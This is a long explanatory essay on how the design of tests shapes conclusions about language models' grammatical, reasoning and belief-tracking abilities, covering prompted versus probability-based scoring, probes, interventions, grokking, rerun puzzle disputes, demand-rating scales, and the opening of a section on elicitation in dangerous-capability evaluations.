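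This is good evidence that the models' poor answers did not come from a general lack of grammatical knowledge. But choosing the better of two sentences is a different task from judging one. A speaker of English can reject "Every child have studied" without hearing the correct version. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* notes that most theories of grammar classify each sentence as grammatical or not, and that a test made up only of pairs cannot check such classifications. The reply therefore succeeds in showing that models register grammatical differences, but the original failures still count against the claim that they can say whether a given sentence is grammatical, at least for those models and prompts.

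### The demand gap

Hu and Frank asked whether less demanding tests help small models more than large ones, a question similar to the one studied in young children in the meta-analysis of false-belief tasks. If test demands hide small models' abilities, the demand gap, which is the difference in score between the less and more demanding tests, should be wider for small models.

They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, from the Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families. For each of four abilities, they compared a more demanding test with a less demanding one.

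| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies between rows of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of fixed answers |
| Resisting a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers |
| Predicting a word | Ask which word comes next | Measure the word's probability directly |
| Recognising grammatical sentences | Ask which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

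In an item of the second kind, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

The gap tended to shrink as models got larger in all four areas. This trend was statistically significant for analogies, word prediction and grammar, though only narrowly for grammar (p = 0.046), and was not significant for resisting tempting answers. In several comparisons, however, the gap for the Pythia models stayed about the same at every size. These models had roughly a tenth as much training text as the others. The Pythia and OLMo models answered the prompted grammar questions at about chance regardless of size.

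Hu and Frank also tested ten checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. On analogies and word prediction, scores rose earlier on the less demanding test. The direct probability of the correct word soon levelled off at a high value, while its probability after a question kept rising. They left out the other two abilities because even the finished model did badly on the demanding tests of them.

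Failing a demanding test is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge in a small model than in a large one. A developer who compares the two only by asking them questions may mistake part of the larger model's advantage in handling questions for greater knowledge of grammar. She may also conclude that a model learned the grammar later in training than it did.

### Guessing and weak preferences

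Part of the gap could arise without any task demands. A model that can't solve a problem will almost never write the right answer, but it will pick the right one of two options about half the time. Hu and Frank measured most of their gaps as differences in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The table applies this measure to invented models that either know an answer or guess, and for which writing the answer adds no difficulty.

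| Problems the model can solve | Score when it writes the answer | Score with two options | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 51% | 3.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 0.7 |

The gap shrinks as ability grows, as Hu and Frank predicted for task demands, and it would still shrink with more than two options. Their results on analogies and tempting answers are therefore weaker evidence of hidden ability than their results on grammar and word prediction. Guessing helped equally on both grammar tests because each had two options, and the word-prediction test had no options to choose from.

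A model can also pass a choice between fixed answers when it is very unlikely to give the correct one. It might assign a probability of 0.002 to the correct answer, $1.50, and 0.001 to the tempting one, $3, leaving 0.997 for everything else. Hu and Frank's smaller models behaved somewhat like this. They slightly favoured correct answers over tempting ones, but gave much more probability to other, unusual answers. The larger models strongly favoured the tempting answers and so failed. Comparing only the two answers might therefore make the smaller models seem more reflective. To guard against this, a tester can report the two answers' total probability as well as which is more likely.

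Fixed options are not always less demanding. Hu and Frank cite research in which models did better when they wrote their own answers, possibly because the wrong options were designed to mislead.

Probabilities can also help to explain a failure. In the n-back task, a test of working memory, a person says whether the current item matches the one n places earlier. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) compared the probabilities that models gave to responses that would be right for different values of n. The strongest model favoured the responses for the correct n from the instructions alone, a middling one needed demonstrations too, and a weak one did not favour them even with demonstrations. The weak model was apparently not doing the task, so its low score is poor evidence of a limited memory.

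### Newer models and more languages

The models in these studies are now old. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) repeated the grammar comparison on six newer model families, with more than 121,000 minimal pairs in 101 languages. All the pairs test agreement, such as whether a verb matches its subject in number. The table shows the gap between direct and prompted accuracy for Gemma 3 models in the seven languages with the most text online. "Post-trained" models were trained further to follow instructions and suit users' preferences.

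| Gemma 3 | 1 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 47 points | 7 points |
| Post-trained models | 23 points | 4 points |

Both methods offer two options, so guessing can't explain this pattern. The pattern supports Hu and Frank's finding in a newer model family. But in the languages with the least text, the gap for post-trained models was only about 4 points at either size. Direct scores in those languages were not far above chance, so the models had little knowledge that prompting could fail to reveal.

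Comparing probabilities directly sometimes gave a lower score than asking the model. The largest post-trained Gemma 4 model averaged 82% across all languages when Chen and Jumelet asked it which sentence was correct, but only 76% when they compared the sentences' probabilities. The base version scored 86% on the probability comparison, so post-training had apparently affected the probabilities more than the answers. One possible reason is that the researchers put the sentences in a chat format for the post-trained models, where a sentence with no request may be unusual. If so, comparing probabilities adds a task demand of its own.

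Chen and Jumelet also looked at the pairs that the Gemma 4 model got right before post-training and wrong afterwards, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" against the same sentence with "remains". The base model had typically given the correct sentence a smaller advantage in log probability in these pairs (a median of 5.0) than in the pairs it continued to get right (8.0). A model therefore seems less likely to keep passing an item after further training if it first passed by a small margin.

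The probabilities a model assigns to bare sentences can underestimate what it can do, even if it has had no post-training. Chen and Jumelet put a short statement before each sentence, such as "This is a sentence in German", written in German. This raised the average score of the largest base models from 82% to 84%, and post-trained models gained most in languages with little text.

### False beliefs in base models

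Researchers can use probabilities to test more than grammar. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on 192 stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate, except that in half of them the character sees the object being moved. Each passage stops just before the name of a place, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the original and new locations. The unfinished sentence is about where the character "thinks" the object is in some passages, and where she "goes" to get it in others.

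They tested base models from the OLMo 2 family in particular detail, after checking that the stories did not appear in the training data. The table converts the models' scores into how often each one favoured the original location. A model that tracked the character's belief perfectly would favour that location 100% of the time when she missed the move and 0% of the time when she saw it.

| Parameters | Ending | She missed the move | She saw the move | Difference |
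|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | "goes" | 25% | 23% | 2 points |
| | "thinks" | 29% | 25% | 4 points |
| 7 billion | "goes" | 4% | 0% | 4 points |
| | "thinks" | 56% | 31% | 25 points |
| 13 billion | "goes" | 54% | 10% | 44 points |
| | "thinks" | 94% | 81% | 13 points |
| 32 billion | "goes" | 83% | 25% | 58 points |
| | "thinks" | 98% | 65% | 33 points |

With "thinks", the model with 13 billion parameters got 94% of the false-belief stories right, compared with 83% for people in an earlier study. But it also chose the original location in 81% of the stories where the character had watched the move, so most of its apparent success came from a general tendency to choose that location after "thinks". There is better evidence that the largest model tracked what the character saw, especially with "goes", although it still made many errors.

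Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the tendency comes from how people use the word. A speaker who says "Alex thinks the shop is open" often implies that it may not be, so a model could learn to associate "thinks" with untrue claims. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which covers 41 models, found that the wording changed people's answers about as much as it changed an average model's. But whether the character had seen the move affected people far more than it affected models. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), which covers models of different sizes and stages of training, found that they were more accurate overall when the character should know where the object was.

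OLMo 2 scored above 80% on BLiMP, a test of grammar, after 0.05% of its training, but it did not beat chance on false-belief stories until it had completed 12.5%. The researchers measured both abilities from probabilities, so the difficulty of answering a question cannot explain the delay. But the stories require a model to keep track of more text, which might explain some of it.

### Abrupt gains and the choice of metric

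Researchers call abilities "emergent" when they seem to be missing from small models and then appear suddenly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these sudden gains come from how researchers score the answers.

A test that accepts only a completely correct answer can make steady improvement look like a jump. If a model has to write ten digits and gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all ten right is p¹⁰.

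| Each digit correct | All ten digits correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who looked only at complete answers might conclude that the ability appeared in the last few rows, although the model had been improving throughout. Schaeffer and his colleagues saw a smoother improvement when they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens. Hu and Frank consider their own findings complementary, because the model size at which an ability seems to appear depends on the test as well as on the model.

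Partial credit can mislead. A pupil who adds 47 and 38 without carrying writes 75 instead of 85. She gets one of the two digits right, but that doesn't show that she half understands carrying. If scores for individual digits rise, pupils may be getting better at addition as a whole or only at the easy parts. To tell which, a tester could separately score the digits that depend on carrying. Complete answers are still the right measure for someone who needs the sum.

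### Probes

Researchers can also examine the calculations that lead to a model's probabilities. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a sentence is acceptable. The training doesn't change the model. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the sentence as acceptable if the total is above a threshold. If the probe does well on sentences it wasn't trained on, the activations contain information about acceptability.

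In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) compared probes with prompts and direct probabilities. They used base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each sentence in a minimal pair, they took the activations at the last token and trained a probe to classify the sentence as acceptable or unacceptable. They trained the probe on four fifths of the sentences and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth of the sentences had been used for testing.

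On syntax, the probes scored 97%, prompted answers scored 56%, and direct probabilities fell in between. He et al. conclude that even direct probabilities underestimate competence, and that probes could provide the true measure of it. The chat versions answered questions about grammar better than the base versions, but their probe scores were almost the same, which suggests that the extra training improved performance more than competence. Probes were less accurate on meaning, such as when distinguishing "A whisk adds air to a mixture" from "A cup adds air to a mixture".

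The probe is trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the prompted model receives none, so some of the probe's success may come from its own training rather than from what the model knows. To check for this, He and colleagues trained probes on random numbers, giving each sentence its own fixed set, and reduced the main score if these probes did better than chance. This check misses shortcuts based on particular words, because random numbers carry no information about the words in a sentence. Suppose all the pairs in a set had plural subjects, as in "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". A probe could then succeed just by detecting "was". Training the probe on plural subjects and testing it on singular ones would reveal this shortcut.

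Even a perfect probe may find information that the model doesn't use. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of her hand, but the hand doesn't use her age to grip a cup. Similarly, activations may contain information about grammar that has no effect on the words the model produces. Whether this information counts as competence depends partly on the definition. If competence is an internal state that explains a capacity, unused information doesn't qualify, because it doesn't explain the capacity. If competence is a capacity to meet a standard, the researcher still has to show that something in the model could use the information. Without such evidence, treating the highest of the prompted, direct and probe scores as the true one is another version of the asymmetric rule.

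### Testing whether a model uses the information

Researchers usually answer this objection by changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. If they remove the information that separates singular from plural subjects and the model no longer favours "has" after "every child", that is good evidence that the model was using that information. They also need to remove something else of similar size as a control, because any large disturbance might damage the output.

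Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran an experiment of this general kind on a chat version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. They recorded its activations for matching stories that ended with "thinks" and with "goes", and subtracted one set from the other. The difference, which they call a "think vector", represents the wording's effect inside the model. They then added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed a different story. For each story, they calculated the vector from the other eleven scenarios, so that it could not contain the answer.

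Adding the vector to stories that ended with "goes" had much the same effect as changing the wording. The model did better when the character had a false belief and worse when she had a true one. Subtracting the vector had the opposite effects, for example raising accuracy on true-belief stories that ended with "thinks". But adding it to false-belief stories that already ended with "thinks" made the model do worse, which doesn't fit the pattern.

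The experiment shows that this information affects the model's answers, but not that the model represents what the character believes. To show that, researchers would have to find the activations that record whether the character saw the move, reverse them, and check that the answer switches from one location to the other while the model still reports correctly where the object is. The intervention explains some of the model's successes as well as its failures, because the information from "thinks" improves its answers about false beliefs and worsens its answers about true ones.

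### A general method behind memorised answers

The clearest example of hidden competence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described networks that quickly memorised the sums they were trained on, did badly on all others for a long time, and then began to get them right. The researchers called this late improvement "grokking".

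Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Their clock had 113 hours, and they trained the network on about 30% of the possible sums. It learned to treat numbers as rotations. On an ordinary clock, adding 5 to 9 means turning the hand nine twelfths of the way round and then another five twelfths. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate a score that is highest when its position matches that of the hand. A simplified version for twelve hours gives candidate c the score

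cos(2π(a + b − c)/12) + cos(2π × 5(a + b − c)/12)

For 9 + 5, the correct answer, 2, scores 1 on each wave, for a total of 2. The second wave separates the correct answer from its neighbours. With the first wave alone, 3 would score 0.87, close to the correct answer's 1, but the second wave contributes −0.87 and brings its total to 0. The highest score for any wrong answer is 1. The real network combines several waves in a similar way.

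The memorised answers also add to these scores. On a sum the network has not seen, they may favour a wrong answer that was right for another sum. The example below uses invented figures for the memorised part.

| Candidate for 9 + 5 | General method | Memorised answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The network outputs 4, even though its general method favours 2. During training, a penalty on large parameters gradually removes the memorised answers, which need many parameters. The general method can then determine the output, and scores on new sums rise sharply, although the method developed more gradually beforehand.

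Nanda and his colleagues supported this account with two interventions. When they kept only the waves used by the general method, the network's results on new sums began to improve well before its normal output did, which shows that the method was there before the scores revealed it. When they removed those waves, the network's results on the sums it had trained on got worse and worse as training went on, which shows that it increasingly relied on the method. Together, these results answer the objection that the information might be present but unused.

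This is much stronger evidence than a list of possible obstacles, but the researchers had advantages that are rare with language models. The network was small, the task had an exact rule, and they could identify the important waves by examining the finished network. Someone who removed one component after another from a large model and reported only the best score would be giving the model many chances to pass. She could guard against this by using one set of problems to choose which components to remove and another to measure the improvement.

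## Disputed failures, and what happened when the tests were rerun

Neel Nanda and his colleagues could show what their small network had learned by examining its internal workings. With larger systems, researchers who dispute a failure usually change the test and run it again.

Firestone offers three guidelines for making such tests fair when they compare people with machines. His examples come from programs that recognise images, whose errors can look bizarre. A change too slight for people to notice can make a program label a photograph of a cat as a dog.

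One guideline is to give the machine human limits. Human eyes blur fine detail, so people may miss the alteration to a photograph because of their eyes rather than their minds. Elsayed and colleagues designed alterations to fool programs fitted with a simulated retina. The successful ones gave the cat visibly doglike features, and people who saw the picture only briefly also took it for a dog.

Another way to rerun a test is to give people the machine's limits. Some image-recognition programs confidently label a pattern of visual noise as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they agreed with the programs more often than chance. The strange labels are therefore weaker evidence of a difference than they seemed, though the result doesn't show that people and programs see the patterns alike.

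A fair comparison sometimes requires testing people and programs on different materials. People can recognise a cropped photograph down to a certain size and then suddenly fail, whereas programs seemed to get worse gradually. But the researchers who reported this difference had picked the crops by testing people. When Funke and colleagues picked them by testing the programs, the programs' accuracy also dropped suddenly.

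One failure survived these checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to say whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not clearly above chance after a million. The networks chose between the same two labels as people, and blurred vision could not explain why people did better. Firestone concludes that networks of this design really lacked the ability. He adds that the conclusion doesn't extend to all machines, because a different design had solved such problems by inefficient brute force.

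### Nested clauses and a few examples

To choose between "is" and "are", a language model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural until it reaches the verb. Yair Lakretz and colleagues studied how small models do this in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). They took an existing network trained on Italian text, trained 19 more like it, and switched off some of the 1,300 internal units in each to see which mattered. When a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb, switching off three units or fewer reduced each network's accuracy to chance.

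A network with so few units for carrying grammatical number should have trouble carrying two at once, as it must in a sentence like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", where "keys" goes with "are" and "man" goes with "holds". The network did fall below chance on the inner verb. Italian speakers also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but stayed above chance.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, repeated the test with transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The English models made almost no errors on the inner verb in "The keys that the man holds are". Adding three words after "man", such as "near the cabinets", pushed their accuracy below the level of guessing, about half right, when the inner subject was singular and the nouns around it were plural.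 The models consistently chose "hold" over "holds", probably because of the surrounding plural nouns and a general bias towards plural verbs.

The researchers had compared the probabilities the models gave the two verbs, so the models had no question to misunderstand. But Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people in the earlier experiment had received instructions and training, while the models saw only bare sentences. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that he then put example sentences before each test sentence. With two examples, the smaller of his two models did at least as well as people, and better on some more complex sentences. The larger one beat people on almost all of them. Eight examples improved both models further. Lampinen also re-examined the human data and found that people may have performed at chance on the hardest sentences at first.

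His models were larger and newer than Lakretz's, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies. But size and age can't explain why the same models improved when they had eight examples instead of two, and a model could not learn English grammar from two sentences. The claim that models are worse than people at these sentences therefore failed when the test was rerun. The failure without examples is still evidence of how the older models predict ordinary text, where nobody supplies examples first.

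Hardt, in *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs* (2025), tested comprehension instead of verb agreement. He gave models sentences such as "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy" and asked "Who saw who?" (The driver saw the student.) He also asked "Who hit who?", because a model could answer the first question just by picking the two nouns closest before "saw". The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on 200 sentences of each kind.

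| Nested clauses | Innermost verb, no examples | Innermost verb, 5 examples | Next verb, no examples | Next verb, 25 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 16.5% | 99.5% |
| 3 | 38.5% | 90% | 1.5% | 100% |
| 4 | 19.5% | 84.5% | 0% | 84% |

Hardt thinks the examples helped GPT-4 interpret the task and so showed more accurately what it knew. He calls its behaviour "much closer to pure competence than human behavior", though he considers it premature to say that GPT-4 has pure competence. Its accuracy still fell as sentences became more deeply nested. When he gave it ten examples and asked whether a sentence was missing a verb, GPT-4 scored 83.5% on sentences with two nested clauses, but only 59% on those with four nested clauses.

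The examples may also have supplied a shortcut, because they always had as many nested clauses as the test sentence. With two nested clauses, the answer to "Who hit who?" is always the second noun followed by the first, so if the examples asked about the same verb, a model could have copied the pattern without working out the structure. Hardt varied the length of the noun phrases to stop models from counting words, and GPT-4 still did well with enough examples. But a rule based on the order of the nouns would have worked on those sentences too. A better control would use examples with two nested clauses and test sentences with three.

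He also compared GPT-4 with nine people, who answered questions about the innermost verb, with 36 answers at each depth. They got 89% right with one nested clause, 61% with two and 53% with three. On two and three clauses, GPT-4 did worse than these people when it was given no examples and much better when it was given five. If the people had no examples, comparing them with GPT-4's five-example scores would repeat the original mistake, this time in GPT-4's favor.

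The scoring method probably explains one low score in the same study. The smallest model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, scored 0.5% on the easiest sentences. Hardt counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording exactly, so the model may have understood the sentences but phrased its answers differently.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, looked for a different shortcut. A model could correctly answer who chased whom because dogs usually chase cats, without analysing the sentence. They paired plausible sentences with implausible ones of the same structure, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". Models that answered without extra reasoning scored about 80% with one nested clause and between 24% and 52% with six. Plausibility made little difference with fewer than three nested clauses, but from three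 onwards the models did better on the plausible sentences, and with six the average gap was more than nine percentage points.

The researchers conclude that models increasingly rely on associations instead of grammar. But the study's implausible sentences often contain clumsy verbs such as "neighed at" and "pedaled past", which could make the structure itself harder to follow. People may also fall back on plausibility when they lose track of a sentence. The study included only 24 people, who read one sentence each, and plausibility helped them at some depths and hindered them at others.

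*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) defends Katzir's view that extra time or memory would not help language models with nested clauses. But the models in this experiment were more accurate when they could reason before answering. They also made new errors, such as refusing to report a relationship that seemed absurd.

Memory may not be the main difficulty for current models. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave people and models the same comprehension questions about seven difficult structures. Models had particular trouble with "garden-path" sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", meaning that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell. The study suggests that garden-path sentences require a reader to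 discard an interpretation, while the other structures strain working memory, which is larger in models than in people. If so, a sentence that fairly tests grammar in people may not do so in models, and vice versa.

### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string puzzle, the solver sees how one string changes and must change another in the same way. If abcd becomes abce, ijkl should become ijkm. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu used such puzzles in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), GPT-3 beat the average human score on most types of letter-string puzzle, although people's scores varied widely.

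This time the dispute began with a success. *Response* (2023) objected that the puzzles could not establish a general ability to reason, and reported that GPT-3 failed simple variants which people still solved. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then tested GPT-3 and later GPT models with invented alphabets, some with the letters moved around and others with letters replaced by symbols. Mitchell reports in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that people solved the new puzzles about as well as the old ones, but the models did substantially worse.

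Here is an item of this kind, made up for illustration. The prompt gives an alphabet in which m and t have swapped places:

a b c d e f g h i j k l t n o p q r s m u v w x y z

One puzzle uses a rearranged alphabet in which e still follows d, but t follows l. If abcd becomes abce, what does ijkl become? The rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet, so the answer is ijkt. Wrong answers can show what a solver did instead.

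| Answer | Likely method |
|---|---|
| ijkt | Moved one place along the alphabet in the prompt |
| ijkm | Moved one place along the ordinary alphabet |
| ijke | Copied the new letter from the first string |

A solver who answers ijkm has found the relation "one place along" but applied it to the wrong alphabet. That might earn partial credit in a test of reasoning by analogy, but it should not in a test of following new rules. The answer ijke also follows a rule, though a less abstract one. The original study's scoring depended on its authors' intuitions about which answer showed abstract reasoning, and Lewis and Mitchell kept the same standard in their own tests.

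Webb and his colleagues replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024). They attributed the failures to the need to count positions in the alphabet, and reported that a model could solve such variants when it was able to write and run code.

Suppose a harder item uses the same alphabet and changes abc to abe. The program looks up c (position 3) and e (position 5) and finds a difference of 2. It then adds 2 to the position of k, the last letter of ijk, which moves it from 11 to 13. The letter at position 13 is t, so the answer is ijt. The computer does the counting, but the model has to identify the difference between positions as the rule and write a program that applies it to the second string.

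This is good evidence that the model could represent the relation, and that difficulty with counting had caused some of the failures. A critic can answer that people solved the puzzles without a computer, but people could look back at the printed alphabet, and perhaps run a finger along it, so the conditions were not identical. Printing a number beside each letter would be a smaller change than giving the model a code tool. As a control, the tester could print the same numbers in a random order. If counting was the only obstacle, the correct numbers should help a great deal and the random ones should not.

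Difficulty with counting letters explains some of the failures better than others. The first item above requires only the letter after l, which a model can find without counting. Lewis and Mitchell also changed puzzles based on short stories and on grids of digits, and in most cases people again handled the changes better than the models did. Counting letters can't explain a failure to match two stories. The rerun with code makes it hard to argue that the models lacked every form of analogical reasoning, but the evidence that the GPT models' unaided reasoning was less robust than people's still stands.

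### Puzzles with thousands of moves

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long chain of thought. They used four kinds of puzzle whose size they could increase. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the researchers took as a sign of a fundamental limit.

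One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of discs with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, you first move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, then move the largest disc to its destination and the n − 1 back on top of it. The number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disc takes one move, so M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disc roughly doubles the length of the answer, but the method stays the same.

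The table assumes that a model writes about ten tokens per move. The last two columns show how often it would complete the whole list if it got each move right with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Complete lists at 99.9% per move | Complete lists at 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
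| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.1% | 4% |

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) appeared the same month. Its human author, who signs as Alex, says in the acknowledgements that the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The comment argues that the tests confused reasoning with "typing", because some answers were too long for a model to write out, and that some of the puzzles were impossible. Readers can check both claims with arithmetic and known results about the puzzles.

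The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 15 discs would take five times that many, so no model could have passed, however well it reasoned. But the list for ten discs fits easily, even if the model writes it once while reasoning and again as its answer, and accuracy had already fallen to about zero by then. The length limit therefore explains the failures on the largest towers but not the drop in accuracy at ten discs.

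Small slips could explain more of the drop in accuracy. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right knows the method almost perfectly, yet it would complete the ten-disc puzzle only about a third of the time. Accuracy fell to zero, though, so the models must have been less reliable than that or made other kinds of errors. Shojaee and colleagues also gave models the solution method in the prompt and saw little improvement, which suggests the main difficulty was carrying out the method rather than discovering it.

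The impossible puzzles were versions of a river-crossing problem. Several actors, each with an agent, have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, there is no solution. The researchers included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures, so even a model that correctly said a puzzle was impossible would have scored zero on it.

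That fault cannot explain every failure on the river crossing either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the reasoning models, failed the puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 crossings, yet it could list the 31 moves for the Tower of Hanoi with five discs. The comment is right that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule gives every move, but in the river crossing the solver has to search for a safe combination each time.

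Later in 2025 Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles without these faults. Given only river crossings that have a solution, models solved some with more than 100 pairs. Such large groups need a boat with at least four seats and can cross by repeating the same few trips, so these puzzles may well be easier than the one with three pairs. For the Tower of Hanoi, the researchers let models give their moves in stages, which kept each answer short, but the models still went wrong at about eight discs.

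| Failure | Proposed cause | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| River crossing, six or more pairs, three seats | No solution exists | Explained |
| River crossing, three pairs | None of the faults applies | Remains |
| Tower of Hanoi, 13 or more discs | Answer exceeds the length limit | No evidence either way, since no model could pass |
| Tower of Hanoi, 8 to 10 discs | Answer exceeds the length limit | Remains |

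In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got a language model to solve the puzzle with 20 discs, which took 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Their software called the model afresh for each move, gave it the current position and a strategy, and used votes among several answers to filter out mistakes. The model could clearly make single moves very reliably, but the software kept track of the position and divided up the task, which the model had failed to do on its own. So the software removed an obstacle if the ability in question is making a correct move, but did part of the work if the ability is following a long procedure unaided.

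The comment recommends accepting other forms of answer, to separate understanding a method from carrying it out. For the Tower of Hanoi, a model could write a short program that prints the moves instead of listing them all itself. But the program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model might reproduce it from memory. A tester could guard against that by changing the rules, for example by forbidding moves between two of the pegs, and asking for a new program. All the models in this dispute date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

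### Rating what each item demands

Disputes like these often start because one side has tested easy items and the other hard ones, and each draws a conclusion about "reasoning" in general. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) proposes a way to avoid this. Researchers rate how much reasoning each item requires and find the level at which the model starts to fail, rather than asking whether it can reason.

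The method has 18 rubrics, written descriptions of what a low or high demand looks like. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the ratings to choose small but informative sets of test items, lists 16 of the scales. They include logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning, understanding other minds, finding relevant information and several kinds of knowledge. The language model GPT-4o rates each item on every scale, from 0 if the item doesn't need the ability to 5 if it needs a great deal of it. Other ratings cover how long an item takes, how unusual it is and how hard it is to guess, which are auxiliary factors in most tests of reasoning.

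Researchers then run a model on the items and plot its success rate at each level of demand. They can treat the level at which it succeeds half the time as its ability on that scale. Suppose a model has an ability of 3 in logical reasoning, and the items make few other demands. Its results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Demand for logical reasoning | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
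| Items answered correctly | 98% | 88% | 50% | 12% | 2% |

One research group might test a model on a benchmark with half its items at level 1 and half at level 2. The model would score 93%, and the group might announce that it can reason. Another group, using items at levels 4 and 5, would see the same model score 7% and might announce that it can't. Both scores are correct and fit an ability of 3, so the disagreement doesn't mean that either test is faulty.

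The ratings could also separate reasoning from length. Adding discs to the Tower of Hanoi makes the answer much longer but requires no new idea, so the rating for length should rise faster than the rating for logical reasoning. If a model's success falls with length on many unrelated tasks, its failure on ten discs is better evidence of trouble with long answers than of trouble with logic. Scrambling the alphabet makes an item more unusual but leaves the relation just as simple. A model that fails unusual items of every sort probably has trouble with unfamiliar material in general.

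The method can also be wrong in ways researchers can detect. They train a separate program, called an assessor, to predict from the ratings whether a model will get a new item right. If the ratings captured everything that matters, models would rarely fail items with low demands. Counting the letters in "strawberry" would get a low rating on nearly every scale, yet models often failed it because of how they receive text. A cluster of such failures suggests a demand that none of the scales covers, which researchers can then test for.

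Human judgement still enters through the rubrics, which describe task demands in terms people understand, and GPT-4o may apply them badly to tasks it cannot do itself. A high ability score may also reflect memorised answers, though the rating for unusual items offers some protection. Because the estimate uses every item, failing an easy item lowers it just as passing a difficult one raises it. This protects against the asymmetric rule, but researchers need to set the ratings before they run the models so that they can't raise an item's rating after seeing a model fail it.

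## Elicitation studies: does more effort reveal an ability or create it?

Researchers who rerun a disputed test usually remove one suspected obstacle at a time. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems, instead try to remove as many obstacles as they can so that the model shows its full ability. They call this elicitation.

Evaluators worry most about false negatives. An evaluator may have a model for a few weeks, while users will have it for months or years, and some will be very good at getting it to do more. If the evaluator concludes that the model can't do something and a user later gets it to do so, the developer has released the model without the safeguards it needed. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists avoiding such underestimates among the institute's key priorities.

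### Ways to raise a score

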